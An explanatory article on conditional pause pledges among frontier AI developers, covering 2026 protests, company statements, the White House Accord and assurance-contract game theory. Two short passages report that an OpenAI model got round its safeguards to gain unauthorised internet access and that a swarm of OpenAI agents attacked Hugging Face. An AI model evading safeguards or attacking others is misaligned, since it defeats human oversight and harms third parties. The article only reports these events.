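# Minimum-Participation Triggers in AI Developers' Pause Pledges

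## What a minimum-participation pause pledge is, and who has made one

A minimum-participation pause pledge is an AI company's promise to pause work on more capable models if enough of its rivals do the same. The pause covers specified work and lasts for a stated time or until a stated condition is met. The clause that makes the promise binding only once enough rivals are also bound is the minimum-participation trigger. The relevant companies are the frontier developers, which train models at or near the most capable level of the day. They are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, with several Chinese firms some months behind.

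In March 2026 a protest group called Stop the AI Race rallied outside the San Francisco offices of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI. Its one demand, which the local news site SFist printed beforehand, was that every chief executive publicly commit to pausing frontier AI development "if every other lab does the same". The group marched again on 11 July, from OpenAI's office to Anthropic's headquarters. *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race* (Sloan, 2026), a marcher's account, put the crowd in the low hundreds. By then the demand was that the chief executive of every major lab commit to pausing "if every other major lab in the world credibly does the same".

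The word "major" keeps a ten-person start-up from blocking the whole arrangement by refusing, "in the world" includes China, and "credibly" means that a rival's press release is not enough. exchange4media's *‘Stop the AI Race’* (2026), which covered the March rally, reported that the organisers did not want an immediate or indefinite shutdown. Sloan joined in July largely because chief executives could conceivably meet the demand. SFist's reporter was more sceptical, writing that getting every Chinese company to agree "seems impossible" and that the group had never spelled out what it wanted anyone to accomplish during the pause.

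### The parts of a pledge

Both complaints concern things that the slogan leaves blank. A pledge that a company could actually sign has to settle six of them.

One part of such a pledge is the trigger set, the group of developers whose participation counts towards the trigger. The phrase "every other major lab in the world" describes a trigger set without naming any developers, so it is unclear whether Cohere, a Canadian developer, is included. Another part is the threshold, which is how much of the trigger set must join before the pledge binds. It can be a number of companies or a share of something such as computing power. The marchers set the threshold at everyone, which is the strictest possible and means that a single refusal releases all the rest.

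Defining which work a pause pledge stops is hard because developers build a model in stages. In pretraining, the long first run, the model learns to predict text from a huge body of data. Post-training then turns the result into something that can follow instructions and reason through problems. A pledge that covered only pretraining could leave most progress unaffected. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz examined pretraining figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 and found little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, models almost three years apart. He concluded that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 had come almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. That conclusion is uncertain because OpenAI based the figures on a small amount of test data.

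A pledge also needs to specify who checks that a rival has stopped and what they get to see. The marchers use the word "credibly" but specify neither. Their sentence also lacks a duration and an exit clause, which sets the terms on which a signatory may resume work. Without an exit clause, nobody knows what happens when one signatory cheats or a company outside the pledge catches up.

In an invented example of a filled-in pledge, Developer A agrees to start no pretraining run above a stated size for six months, beginning on the day that four of five named rivals have signed the same text. Outside inspectors will have access to every signatory's data centres. A may resume early if the inspectors find another signatory training, or if a developer outside the pledge releases a model better than A's best. A company negotiating with A will dispute every number and name in these terms.

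Read literally, "does the same" means that each company must pause once the others have paused. If they all wait for the others to go first, they could keep that promise forever without anyone stopping. A pledge can avoid this by making the condition depend on the others' promises, so that each company becomes bound once enough others are bound, and they all stop together. Michaël Trazzi, who organised the marches, seems to have had something like this in mind. In March, exchange4media quoted him as saying that enforcement would come "once we have everyone agreeing on this conditional pause".

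### Other kinds of pause

A company can also pause without conditions. In November 2026, Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks and asked nothing of its rivals.

A developer can instead tie its pause to danger, stopping when its own model or its own security crosses some line. Anthropic once committed to pause if its AI became too dangerous, and the marchers were angry that it had dropped the commitment. In September 2026, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating most of its capable models after an internal model got round its safeguards and gained unauthorised internet access. Proposals for evaluation-based coordinated pausing combine the two conditions, since one developer's failed safety test would stop every participant.

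A danger trigger depends on a measurement that people trust, but a company testing its own models has a strong incentive to interpret the results favorably. When the trigger is met, that company stops while its rivals continue. A participation trigger doesn't require agreement about how dangerous any model is. A company that thinks the risk is small can still sign, because it gives up little until the others join. But if one rival hasn't signed, the pledge can remain inactive even in an obvious emergency.

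### Why a lone pause is costly

Suppose two developers, A and B, are about equally strong. If both pause, both get time to make their models safer and neither loses ground. If A pauses alone, it loses customers, staff and investors to B and gains little safety, because B releases its next model anyway. The same is true for B if it pauses alone. Each does better for itself by continuing, whatever the other does, so they both race, though each would have preferred a joint pause. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) used the term for the AI companies' position that July.

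Economists would describe the safety that a pause provides as a public good, a benefit that nobody can keep others from enjoying and that one person can enjoy without leaving less for the rest. Clean air is the usual example. If a pause lowers the risk of a catastrophe, it lowers it for the company that kept training as well as for the one that stopped. A party that stays out and enjoys what the others provide is a free rider. When developers outside a pause continue or speed up, they also undo some of its benefit, as a polluter can undo a neighbor's efforts to keep the air clean. This loss is called leakage.

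Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given the most concrete estimate of how much a pause sets a developer back. In *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, he calls a six-week delay "substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. The report also cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. If that's right, six weeks of lost work in late 2026 equals roughly three months of progress at the 2025 pace. OpenAI also said that its September pause hurt it competitively. Axios estimated that roughly 40% of the stock market depends on the AI story, so investors also have reason to dislike a halt.

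There is some evidence the other way. Anthropic's shares closed up 15.9% on the day it announced its delay. The delay may not explain the rise, because Anthropic had kept releasing products throughout and, as Tech Trenches' critical blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* pointed out, index funds had to buy the stock that afternoon. Amodei also argues more generally that acting first can benefit a company. In what he calls a race to the top, a company adopts a safety practice, recruits cite it as their reason for joining, and rivals copy it to compete for the same people. This may well be true of practices that require little sacrifice. It's less obvious that rivals would copy a halt in training, since they gain most from the halt by continuing to train.

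The participation trigger is meant to prevent the worst outcome, in which one developer pauses while another races ahead. If A promises to pause only when B does, B must choose between racing against A and pausing together. If both prefer a joint pause to a joint race, both should sign. The argument depends heavily on that assumption, which at least one of the chief executives concerned has publicly doubted.

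### What companies had said by spring 2026

The organisers of the March rally supported their demand with a list of the companies' earlier statements, and SFist reproduced the list. Every statement on it is a condition of some sort, but hardly any is the condition the marchers wanted.

The oldest commitment is in OpenAI's charter, which the organisers summarised as a promise to stop competing if another lab is closer to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that matches people across most kinds of work. On that summary, the clause depends on a rival's lead, and OpenAI would stand aside while the rival continued. The clause has no participation trigger because it doesn't require any other company to stop, let alone a minimum number of them.

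Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, came closer. The organisers of a September 2025 protest against his company said that he declared himself open to a conditional pause, their main request, at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. PauseAI (2026), another campaign group, reported that he supported a pause in principle. Both accounts come from people who want him to hold that view. Neither includes a list of companies or a number, and being open to a pause falls short of promising to pause.

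Amodei's remark at the same meeting was vaguer. The organisers quoted him as saying that he would "figure something out" if he and Hassabis were the only ones in the race. The trigger set here has two members, and the remark implies that a pause gets harder with each company added. Because he was describing a hypothetical race with fewer competitors, the remark doesn't commit Anthropic to anything in the current one.

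In February, Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules on which safeguards it must have before building or releasing more capable models. The marchers complained that it had "quietly dropped" its commitment to pause. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that under the new version, 3.0, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

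So competitors entered the policy as a reason to keep going. Under a participation trigger, Anthropic would stop because its rivals had stopped, whereas under the condition Semafor described, it would stop only if it were comfortably ahead. Several closely matched companies could all have that policy without any of them ever pausing. Amodei says the leading American developers are a few months apart at most, so close competition is the normal case.

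### Anthropic's June statement and the employees' petition

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became, according to Axios, the first frontier developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. Sloan reprinted the central passage of the Anthropic Institute's post, and it comes closer to the marchers' sentence than anything else the companies have published. Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development, so that alignment research (work on making AI systems act as people intend) and social institutions could keep up. It promised to help build systems that would let developers verify that others around the world had stopped, and that no bad actor was using a joint slowdown to get ahead in secret. If such systems existed, Anthropic wrote, "we expect that we would" slow down or pause, provided that developers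 "at or near the frontier" verifiably did the same.

Anthropic's statement defines the trigger set by position, without naming companies, and gives more attention to proof than to anything else. It sets no threshold, since "other developers at or near the frontier" could mean all or most of them, and a company could defend either reading. It also doesn't specify the work that would stop, the duration or the exit terms. Unlike the marchers' commitment, it first requires verification systems that do not yet exist. The word "expect" makes it a forecast of what Anthropic would do, which the company could fail to meet without breaking its word.

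Tech Trenches called this "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". The criticism is fair for a pledge that needs every rival to take part, but weaker for conditional pledges in general, because a lower threshold would let the pledge bind even if one rival held out. Anthropic's wording allows a lower threshold but does not require one.

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement signed in July by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, warned that automating AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control the results, and that each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down unilaterally. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing the field. The signatories included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder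 of Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the language.

The statement commits no company to anything, so it has no trigger or threshold. But it does show that many insiders accept the diagnosis. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, commented that he would like the labs to begin designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no individual actor was willing to stop alone. Others have since proposed bypassing the executives through strikes in which staff at each company would stop work only if staff at rival companies did too, as in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*.

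### September 2026: pacing, and the White House Accord

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a plan with almost the same name as the petition. He wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they improve their models. Two things had persuaded him: AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI, and an incident that summer in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. He wrote that pacing means taking enough time to make models safe, with outsiders to confirm it, and "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

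Amodei's plan has three steps, which differ mainly in how many others have to take part. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Anthropic committed to this on its own, without conditions. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. This needs the whole industry and, in places, the government's help with the law. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreement with authoritarian ones. Amodei gave no minimum number of participants for the second or third step and did not say what Anthropic would do if some refused.

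*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei's view that pacing among democracies can go no further than the lead American companies have over China, because beyond that point Chinese projects would pull ahead. By this leakage argument, if the lead is six to twelve months, a pause among American companies alone can last at most that long, and a longer one needs China in the trigger set. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, an Associated Press report that ran in the Los Angeles Times, describes how Amodei ranked possible international agreements from most to least feasible: a ban on plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons; testing models before release; a speed limit on AI that improves itself; and a "full pacing, or even 'pause'", in which governments agree to hold back the overall rate of development.

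The replies came within hours. Elon Musk, who runs xAI (by then renamed SpaceXAI), posted "Dario is right". Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. None of the three attached a condition or promised to stop anything. Altman stressed that pacing does not mean stopping, and he expected progress to stay rapid, only slower than it otherwise could be. He matched the commitment on embedded evaluators and said that OpenAI needn't wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before working on safety. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, the world would know it had been a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules written to suit the companies they govern.

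Less than three weeks later, on 29 September, most of these companies did sign a joint agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The signatories were President Trump and six executives: Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Musk, and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. Each company agrees to run internal controls on what its models can do and how they behave during training and deployment. An internal team checks those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator then assesses them, and an independent committee of the board oversees the whole process. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the companies will also meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and that the accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

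The accord's reported terms contain no pause, slowdown or trigger. The signatories make parallel promises, each about its own models, and commit to the controls whether or not the law ever requires them. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* noted that the accord is not legally enforceable, although Trump called it "morally binding", and that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the meeting without signing. The next day, according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), Zuckerberg said the accord should give people more confidence that each lab's technology would work as intended. He praised controls and audits but did not mention pace.

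Still, the accord's six signatories promised to keep meeting, which gives the American developers a forum where they could negotiate a participation trigger if they wanted one.

### November 2026: common limits and a six-week delay

Over the autumn, the companies began to look for something specific to agree on. In October, Altman told OpenAI's staff about three pacing proposals that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*. The article cast doubt on how easily all the frontier developers could agree on any of them.

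On 22 November Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, publicly proposed "common limits" that developers would commit not to cross until people can understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet some concrete milestone. Davidmanheim (2026) reprinted the passage in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*. The limits would rest partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text (lower is better). Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities when models reach a log perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70. That range is an extrapolation, and he has not proposed it as the ceiling.

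bdnews24's *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026) reported that Altman backed him in a post and suggested that the meetings promised under the White House Accord could take up the measure. Davidmanheim immediately pointed out that Anthropic's models split text into more pieces per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per piece, so a common ceiling that ignored this difference would stop Anthropic sooner. A company could reasonably refuse to sign for that reason alone.

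Pachocki's passage describes a danger trigger that every company is meant to share. Its threshold is a level of capability, though without a settled figure. The passage doesn't specify how many companies, or which ones, must accept the ceiling before it binds any of them. A participation trigger would specify this, so that if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic accepted the ceiling and Meta did not, it would be clear whether the three were still bound.

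Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, moved away from a joint pause and towards legislation. He wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe AI is possible. In brackets he added that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise, a danger trigger that depends only on Anthropic's own opinion. His proposed legislation has five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and pacing. One speed limit would bar developers from using their latest models to train successors for 60 to 90 days, and the government could halt development of a model too powerful to contain, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*.

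A law of this kind serves part of the purpose of a participation trigger. It binds every company in the country at once, so none of them has to ask whether enough others have joined. It does not apply in China, so Amodei relies on the American lead and export controls there.

The same essay announced steps that Anthropic would take without waiting for anyone else. Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, mainly to improve its alignment and the security around its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy). It will extend the delay if the safety work isn't good enough by January. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduced the passage on the forum LessWrong. The passage attributes the decision to Anthropic's own standards, says that no incident prompted it, and mentions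 rivals only to show what Anthropic gives up by delaying. Anthropic also adopted an experimental 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable.

This pause covers specified work and has an approximate duration and an exit condition. None of the earlier conditional statements specified all three. But Tech Trenches observed that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date, and nobody outside would see the day pretraining starts. The company's filing for its stock market listing, dated 26 October, had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month". Tech Trenches took that as good evidence that something had moved, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But Anthropic alone decides when the exit condition is met, and a rival thinking of matching the delay has nothing it could check.

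OpenAI leaders Altman and Brockman published an essay on the same day. They argued for limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities, with safeguards in place before each successive level. They also wanted common industry standards, so that a company that takes longer to test and secure its systems does not lose out to faster ones. The same worry motivates participation triggers, but Altman and Brockman did not say that OpenAI would stop if some number of other developers did.

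Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, objected to Amodei's order of events. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) thinks that very low risk requires many years of slowdown, far more than the American lead over China allows, and so probably an international deal. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the offer is serious, and then negotiate. If China turned out to be set on racing regardless, development would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. Because the pause wouldn't depend on China's behaviour to begin, it could start immediately. But the companies would have to pause alone, at least during the talks, and all of them say they can't do that.

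### Whether anyone has signed

The table covers the statements about a company's own conduct. "None" in the last column means the reported wording gives no number or share of developers that must join.

| Statement | Date | What it depends on | Participation threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, in the marchers' summary | Before 2026 | Another lab being closer to AGI | None |
| Hassabis at Davos, in the marchers' account | January 2026 | Other developers pausing | None |
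| Amodei at Davos, in the marchers' account | January 2026 | Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind being in the race | Two companies, as a hypothetical |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0, as Semafor reported it | February 2026 | Anthropic having a significant lead | None |
| Anthropic Institute post | June 2026 | Working verification, and others at or near the frontier slowing or pausing | None |
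| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | 12 September 2026 | Nothing | Not applicable; no pause |
| White House Accord | 29 September 2026 | Nothing | Not applicable; no pause |
| Pachocki's common limits (a proposal) | 22 November 2026 | A shared measure of capability | None |
| Anthropic's pretraining delay | 30 November 2026 | Anthropic's own safety standard | Not applicable |

As of 2 December 2026, none of these is a signed pledge with a defined trigger. The June post comes closest, with a trigger set of sorts but no threshold. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026), a Brazilian report of 23 November, said explicitly that Pachocki's essay announced no agreement between companies and no rule in force. A private agreement could exist without appearing in these sources, but executives who already had one would have little reason to keep asking for common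 limits in public.

There is also some doubt about whether the companies want such a pledge. On 2 December thezvi discussed the blogger Scott Alexander's request that Amodei say plainly whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if, and only if, it included all the relevant parties. Including authoritarian states would resolve Amodei's objection about them, but not his other two objections, which are the benefits forgone and his belief that safe AI is possible. thezvi guessed that Amodei would still oppose a full pause.

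## How an assurance contract works

A pledge with a participation trigger is a kind of assurance contract, a promise to contribute that binds the signer only if enough others promise too. Crowdfunding websites use the same rule. Backers pledge money towards a target, and nobody pays if the campaign misses it. Economists developed the theory for projects such as dikes, bridges and lighthouses, and most of it applies to AI companies, with some exceptions.

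### Schelling's many-player dilemma

With more than two developers, a company can pause alongside some competitors while others continue. The economist Thomas Schelling analyzed this kind of situation in 1973. His paper *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* begins with ice hockey players, who kept playing without helmets even after a stick injured the brain of Teddy Green of the Bruins. One player admitted to *Newsweek* that this was foolish, but he went without a helmet because the others did. He thought nobody would mind if the league made helmets compulsory. Don Awrey announced after the injury that he would start wearing one, but Schelling remarked that television viewers in Boston knew he still didn't.

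Schelling studied either-or choices in which each person's result depends on how many others choose the same way. He assumed identical players, so that only the number on each side matters, and for the most part he assumed that everyone can see what the others are doing. He then extended the prisoner's dilemma to any number of players with four conditions:

- Everyone faces the same two options with the same payoffs.
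- One option is better for the individual, whatever the others do.
- Each person is better off the more of the others choose the opposite option, the restrained one.
- There is some number k, greater than one, such that k people who all show restraint do better than if nobody had, even though the rest carry on as before. A group smaller than k does not.

k is the size of the smallest group whose members gain from an agreement among themselves. Schelling expected them to resent the free riders, who do even better. If k equals the whole population, only an agreement that includes everybody is worth signing.

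### Five developers and one pledge

For example, suppose there are five equal developers. A developer that pauses loses 3 units of payoff because it loses customers and falls behind competitors. Each pause also gives every developer, including the one that pauses, 1 unit by lowering the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt them all. If m developers pause, each of them gets m − 3 and each of the others gets m.

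A developer that pauses alone gets 1 − 3, a loss of 2. If all five pause, each gets 5 − 3, a gain of 2. But whatever the others do, a developer gets 2 more by continuing, because it saves the cost of 3 and loses only the 1 that its own pause would have brought it. So all five continue and each gets 0. This is a dilemma of Schelling's kind with k equal to four, because three developers that pause together only break even, while four get 1 each. The fifth, which continues, then gets 4.

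The five developers are now offered a pledge that reads, "I will pause if all five of us sign this." If the other four have signed, a developer gets 2 by signing and 0 by refusing, because its refusal releases everybody. If any of the other four has refused, the pledge fails and the developer gets 0 either way. Signing is never worse than refusing, and it is better when the other four have signed, so game theorists say that signing weakly dominates. A developer can no longer free ride, because if it stays out there is no pause to benefit from. Each developer is a pivotal signatory, meaning that the pledge would miss its threshold without it.

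However, "nobody signs" is still a Nash equilibrium, meaning no developer can gain by changing its own choice alone. If none of the others has signed, a developer gets 0 whether it signs or refuses. Every other combination in which two or more developers refuse is also an equilibrium. The five developers can sign or refuse in 32 combinations, of which 27 are equilibria, and only one of the 27 produces a pause.

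The number of useless equilibria grows quickly with the size of the group. Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, puts it at over 33 million for 25 people. (His formula wrongly includes the 25 cases with a single refuser, who would gain by joining, but this barely changes the total.)

### What a refund fixes

In *Participation and the provision of discrete public goods* (1984), the economist Thomas Palfrey and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal compared two rules for funding a threshold public good, which a group gets only if enough members contribute. Each member can make one fixed contribution. If too few do, contributors lose their money under one rule and get it back under the other.

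They found that every pure-strategy equilibrium without a refund, meaning one where nobody chooses at random, is also an equilibrium with a refund, and that the refund can add more. Suppose a pause by the five developers is useless unless all of them take part, and a developer that stops loses 3 whether or not the others follow. Without a refund, there are only two such equilibria, everyone pausing and nobody pausing, because if only one to four developers pause, each of them would rather go back to work. With a refund there are 27, because a developer loses nothing by signing when someone else is going to refuse, but gains nothing either.

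Palfrey and Rosenthal's results are more favorable to refunds when players do choose at random. For each random equilibrium without a refund, there is a corresponding one with a refund that has more expected contributors. These equilibria disappear as the group gets large, but five developers are a small group.

Alexander Tabarrok, the economist who later added a bonus to the refund, used the example of a town facing a flood to explain the refund's limits. The town needs a dike six feet high, and a lower one is worthless. A resident who works on it while the others stay home loses 100. If the dike is built, each worker ends with 900 and each resident who stayed home ends with 950. Residents may therefore stay home because they fear wasting their work or because they hope to get the dike without helping. If the mayor announces that work will start only when enough people turn up, nobody wastes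 any effort, but a resident still does better by staying home if enough others work. If he announces that work will start only when everyone agrees to help, a resident who stays home gets nothing, and helping becomes an equilibrium even for selfish people.

Tabarrok also imagined a town where nobody would knowingly free ride, but nobody knows this about their neighbours. The town might still not build the dike. Similarly, the heads of five AI companies could all want a joint pause but keep training because each doubts that the others would pause.

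Small costs make this doubt worse. Tabarrok's residents have to walk to the town hall to sign up, and that effort leaves only two equilibria, one where everyone signs and one where no one does. Suppose that legal work and explanations to investors make signing cost each developer 0.1. A developer then signs only if it thinks there is more than a 5% chance that all four others will. If it treats the four decisions as independent, it has to think each rival more than about 47% likely to sign.

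The economists Mark Bagnoli and Barton Lipman reached a more hopeful conclusion in 1989. They let people contribute any amount, with a refund if the total fell short, and discarded equilibria that survive only if nobody ever makes a mistake. Suppose each developer has a tiny chance of signing by accident. Then there is a tiny chance that the other four all sign, which makes signing worth slightly more than refusing, so "nobody signs" is no longer an equilibrium. But Cason and Zubrickas (2019), in *Donation-Based Crowdfunding with Refund Bonuses*, point out that this argument rules out low-contribution outcomes only when people have a single project to support.

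### Paying signers if the pledge fails

Tabarrok's own solution, the dominant assurance contract, pays people who signed if the contract fails. An entrepreneur offers each of N people the same terms. If at least K accept, each accepter pays S, and the entrepreneur builds something worth V to each of the N people. If fewer than K accept, nobody pays S, and the entrepreneur gives each accepter a bonus, F. Tabarrok assumed that everyone is identical, risk-neutral and knows all these numbers, and that a court would enforce the contract.

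If K equals N, everyone has to accept. Someone who thinks the others will all accept gets V − S by accepting and nothing by refusing, while someone who thinks they won't gets F by accepting and nothing by refusing. As long as V is greater than S and F is above zero, accepting is strictly dominant, meaning it is the best choice whatever anyone believes about the others. Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) gives the example of a donor who expects success. He knows he won't get the bonus, but he pays $80 for something worth $100 to him, and refusing would leave him with nothing.

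Since everyone accepts, the entrepreneur never has to pay the bonus. Tabarrok compares this to deposit insurance, which stops bank runs by promising money that nobody then needs to claim.

For the developers, V is 5, S is 3, and a bonus of 0.5 is enough. The table shows one developer's payoff at thresholds of five and four when that bonus is offered.

| Other developers that sign | Threshold five: sign | Threshold five: stay out | Threshold four: sign | Threshold four: stay out |
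|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1 or 2 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

With a threshold of five, signing gives a developer a higher payoff than staying out in every row. With a threshold of four, signing gives a lower payoff in the bottom row, where four others have already signed and the fifth developer gets 4 by staying out and 2 by joining. The bonus doesn't change this because it is paid only if the pledge fails, and four signatures are enough for the pledge to succeed.

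Tabarrok showed that when V is at least S and K is below N, exactly K people accept in every pure-strategy equilibrium, so the town still gets its dike. Likewise, any four of the five developers sign and still gain 1 each, while the fifth gets 4. Each would rather be the fifth, which makes the threshold harder to choose than it looks. Tabarrok also found that accepting is dominant at any threshold if only accepters can use the good. Safety from a catastrophe can't be limited to signatories, but a government could in principle offer them a separate benefit, such as eligibility for certain contracts. In the example, that benefit would have to be worth more than 2 to the fifth developer to make signing the better choice.

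### Refunds and bonuses in the laboratory

Many real campaigns fail, although Bagnoli and Lipman's argument implies that a lone campaign with a refund will succeed whenever the project is worth its cost. Cason and Zubrickas report that the crowdfunding site Kickstarter had funded about 36% of its 420,650 projects by October 2018. Of the failures, 21% had raised nothing and another 63% had raised no more than a fifth of their target. Many of the failed projects probably weren't worth funding, but an experimenter can rule out that explanation by making sure that every project is.

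*Enhancing fundraising with refund bonuses* (Cason and Zubrickas, 2017) reports the first such test of the bonus. Everyone pledged at the same time to a single project, and the bonus was 25%, 50% or 75% of the pledge. Groups of ten with an ordinary refund reached the target only 20% to 30% of the time. Bonuses raised that rate, but it fell again when they were very large, as the theory had predicted. In theory, contributors always reach the target only if the total bonus on offer is no more than the good's net value. In the developers' case the net value is 10, so the limit is 2 each. Above that, every signer would be better off if the pledge failed. A developer would lose its bonus by refusing to sign, but it could quietly encourage a rival to refuse.

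Their 2019 study looked more like real crowdfunding. It put 120 Purdue University students into groups of ten. Each student had a private value for each project, drawn at random between 20 and 100, and the group had to pledge 300 in total to fund one. For two minutes the students could pledge any amount at any time and see one another's pledges appear, but they couldn't take a pledge back. If the total reached 300, everyone received their own value, including those who had given nothing. With only one project available, groups succeeded 58% of the time with an ordinary refund, and bonuses made no significant difference. With two projects available, success with an ordinary refund dropped to about 30%, and a 20% bonus brought it back to about 60%.

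In *Early refund bonuses increase successful crowdfunding*, Cason, Tabarrok and Zubrickas (2021) always offered two projects and added a bonus only for pledges made in the first minute. They reported on 280 students. Each project cost 300 and was worth at least 469 to the group as a whole, so whenever a project failed, the group was worse off than if it had been funded.

| Rule | Projects funded | Average shortfall when unfunded |
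|---|---|---|
| Refund only | 74 of 170 (43.5%) | 86.2 |
| Refund plus a 20% bonus on any pledge | 133 of 220 (60.5%) | 29.0 |
| Refund plus a 20% bonus on first-minute pledges | 154 of 230 (67.0%) | 49.8 |

Both bonuses did significantly better than the plain refund. The gap between the two bonuses could be due to chance. About 22% of students gave nothing in the failed campaigns without a bonus, compared with about 8% in the failed campaigns with one.

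Cason and colleagues also showed that early pledges shouldn't matter on payoffs alone, because a refundable pledge isn't a sunk cost. But without a bonus, campaigns that started slowly mostly failed, and students who saw little cooperation in the first minute were less likely to contribute in the second. The researchers' explanation is that people treat early pledges as a sign of whether others intend to cooperate. If company boards reason the same way, the first developer to sign a pledge changes the others' expectations even though its signature doesn't bind anyone yet.

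In theory the organiser never pays the bonus, but a third or more of the bonus campaigns failed, and each failure would have cost the organiser money. Foresight Institute's *Dominant Assurance Contracts*, a summary of a talk by Tabarrok, also puts the failure rate at about 33%. In *Supporting Private Provision of Ecosystem Services Through Assurance Contracts in Environmental Markets*, Liu, Li and Swallow (2020) added a pilot field trial to their laboratory experiments, raising money to pay farmers to manage their land differently.

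These results are decent evidence that refunds alone often fail and that a modest payment to contributors when the target is missed helps. They are weaker evidence about frontier developers. The students earned about $26 each and weren't one another's competitors. They could contribute any amount, and the target was about half of what the projects were worth to them, so a group could succeed with several members giving nothing. By contrast, a pledge among five companies that requires unanimity fails if one of them refuses.

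The result about competing projects may be the most useful one for a pause, because the AI industry already has several pacing proposals. A company that prefers one may hold back from signing another, so both can fail even if most companies would accept either. The laboratory results suggest settling on a single text before asking anyone to sign.

### Who could pay an AI company

Tabarrok's entrepreneur can afford to promise a bonus because success brings in at least K payments of S. A developer that pauses loses 3 in business and competitive position, but nobody receives that 3. A bonus for AI companies therefore has to come from someone who wants the pause for reasons other than revenue.

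The signatories can't fund the bonuses themselves. If four companies sign and the fifth refuses, the four bonuses of 0.5 total 2, and if the money comes from those four, they are only paying themselves. Collecting a deposit from all five beforehand and sharing out the refuser's part wouldn't help, because a company that intends to refuse won't pay the deposit. Cason and Zubrickas calculated that a crowdfunding site could cover its bonuses with a 6% surcharge on successful campaigns, which works for a site that runs thousands of them. A pause pledge is a single campaign, with no successful ones to surcharge, so it would need their other suggestion, a third-party donor.

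The size of the bonus the donor must fund depends on how well the parties know one another's payoffs. When the payoffs are common knowledge, the bonus can be tiny. In the developers' case, 0.01 works as well as 0.5, provided it exceeds the cost of signing. If that cost is only some legal fees, a foundation could probably cover it.

But Tabarrok also worked out a version in which each person's value for the good is private and equally likely to be anywhere between zero and a maximum. The entrepreneur's best offer then succeeds only about half the time, and in a large group the bonus has to be roughly as big as the payment S. For the developers, that would mean offering each signer something close to 3, the whole cost of the pause. Success is much more likely when people's values lie close together. The LessWrong post *scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts* argues that such contracts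 can't raise much under realistic conditions, because it is hard to find many people who are certain to value the good above some floor. Five named companies are easy to find, but it is difficult to learn what a pause is worth to each of them.

A government could reward companies with something other than cash, such as computing time, faster permits for data centres or preference in public contracts. It would find it hard to explain to voters why it was rewarding rich companies for a pause that didn't happen.

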